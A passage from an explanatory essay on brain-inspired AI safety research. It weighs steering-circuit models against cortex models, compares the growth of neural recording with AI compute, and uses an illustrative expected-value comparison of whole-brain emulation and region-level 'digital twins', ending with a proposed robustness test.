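The danger is greater for research on learning and planning, where excluding steering circuits as a precaution could backfire. In Byrnes's view, researchers would look to the cortex for better learning algorithms and to the hypothalamus and brainstem for the origins of kindness. A rule that permitted models of the cortex but not of the steering circuits would favour work on capability over work on motives. Funders could partly correct this by paying for research on steering circuits that doesn't involve running models of them, such as wiring maps and recordings from animals.

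### Whether the research can arrive in time

Neuroscience advances more slowly than AI. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI has been doubling in less than a year. Over five years, these recording rates would give about twice as many neurons with electrodes and nine times as many with imaging, while a doubling time of ten months would give 64 times as much computing power. Gains from more recordings also tend to be gradual, because each equal increase in accuracy requires multiplying the amount of data.

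Timing matters more for whole emulations than for region-level models. The roadmap's optimistic estimate is that a map of a human brain's wiring could be within reach in less than ten years for under a billion dollars, but only if new microscopy methods work out, and a map isn't a working emulation. If AI outperforms the best human researchers within a few years, as many forecasters now expect, an emulated person will come too late to be the first system to do so. Suppose a whole emulation would be worth 100 units to AI safety but has a 1% chance of arriving in time, while a sensory twin would be worth 4 units and has a 50% chance. The twin then has twice the expected value, 2 units against 1. With these invented numbers, premise 5 could be true even though the twin does very little.

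Advanced AI might also speed up neuroscience. Bradley and Saad note that AI already helps automate parts of the work, such as tracing neurons in microscope images. But faster neuroscience would bring whole emulations closer too, so region-level models would lose some of the advantage of being available first.

Researchers could test the robustness claim without new animals by using existing digital twins to guide a modern vision network, combining this with adversarial training, and comparing the result with the best standard defence at the same amount of compute. Mineault and colleagues called in 2024 for comparisons with the best defences. If the brain-guided network didn't do better, the robustness claim would depend on the hope that researchers can discover the brain's method and write it down.
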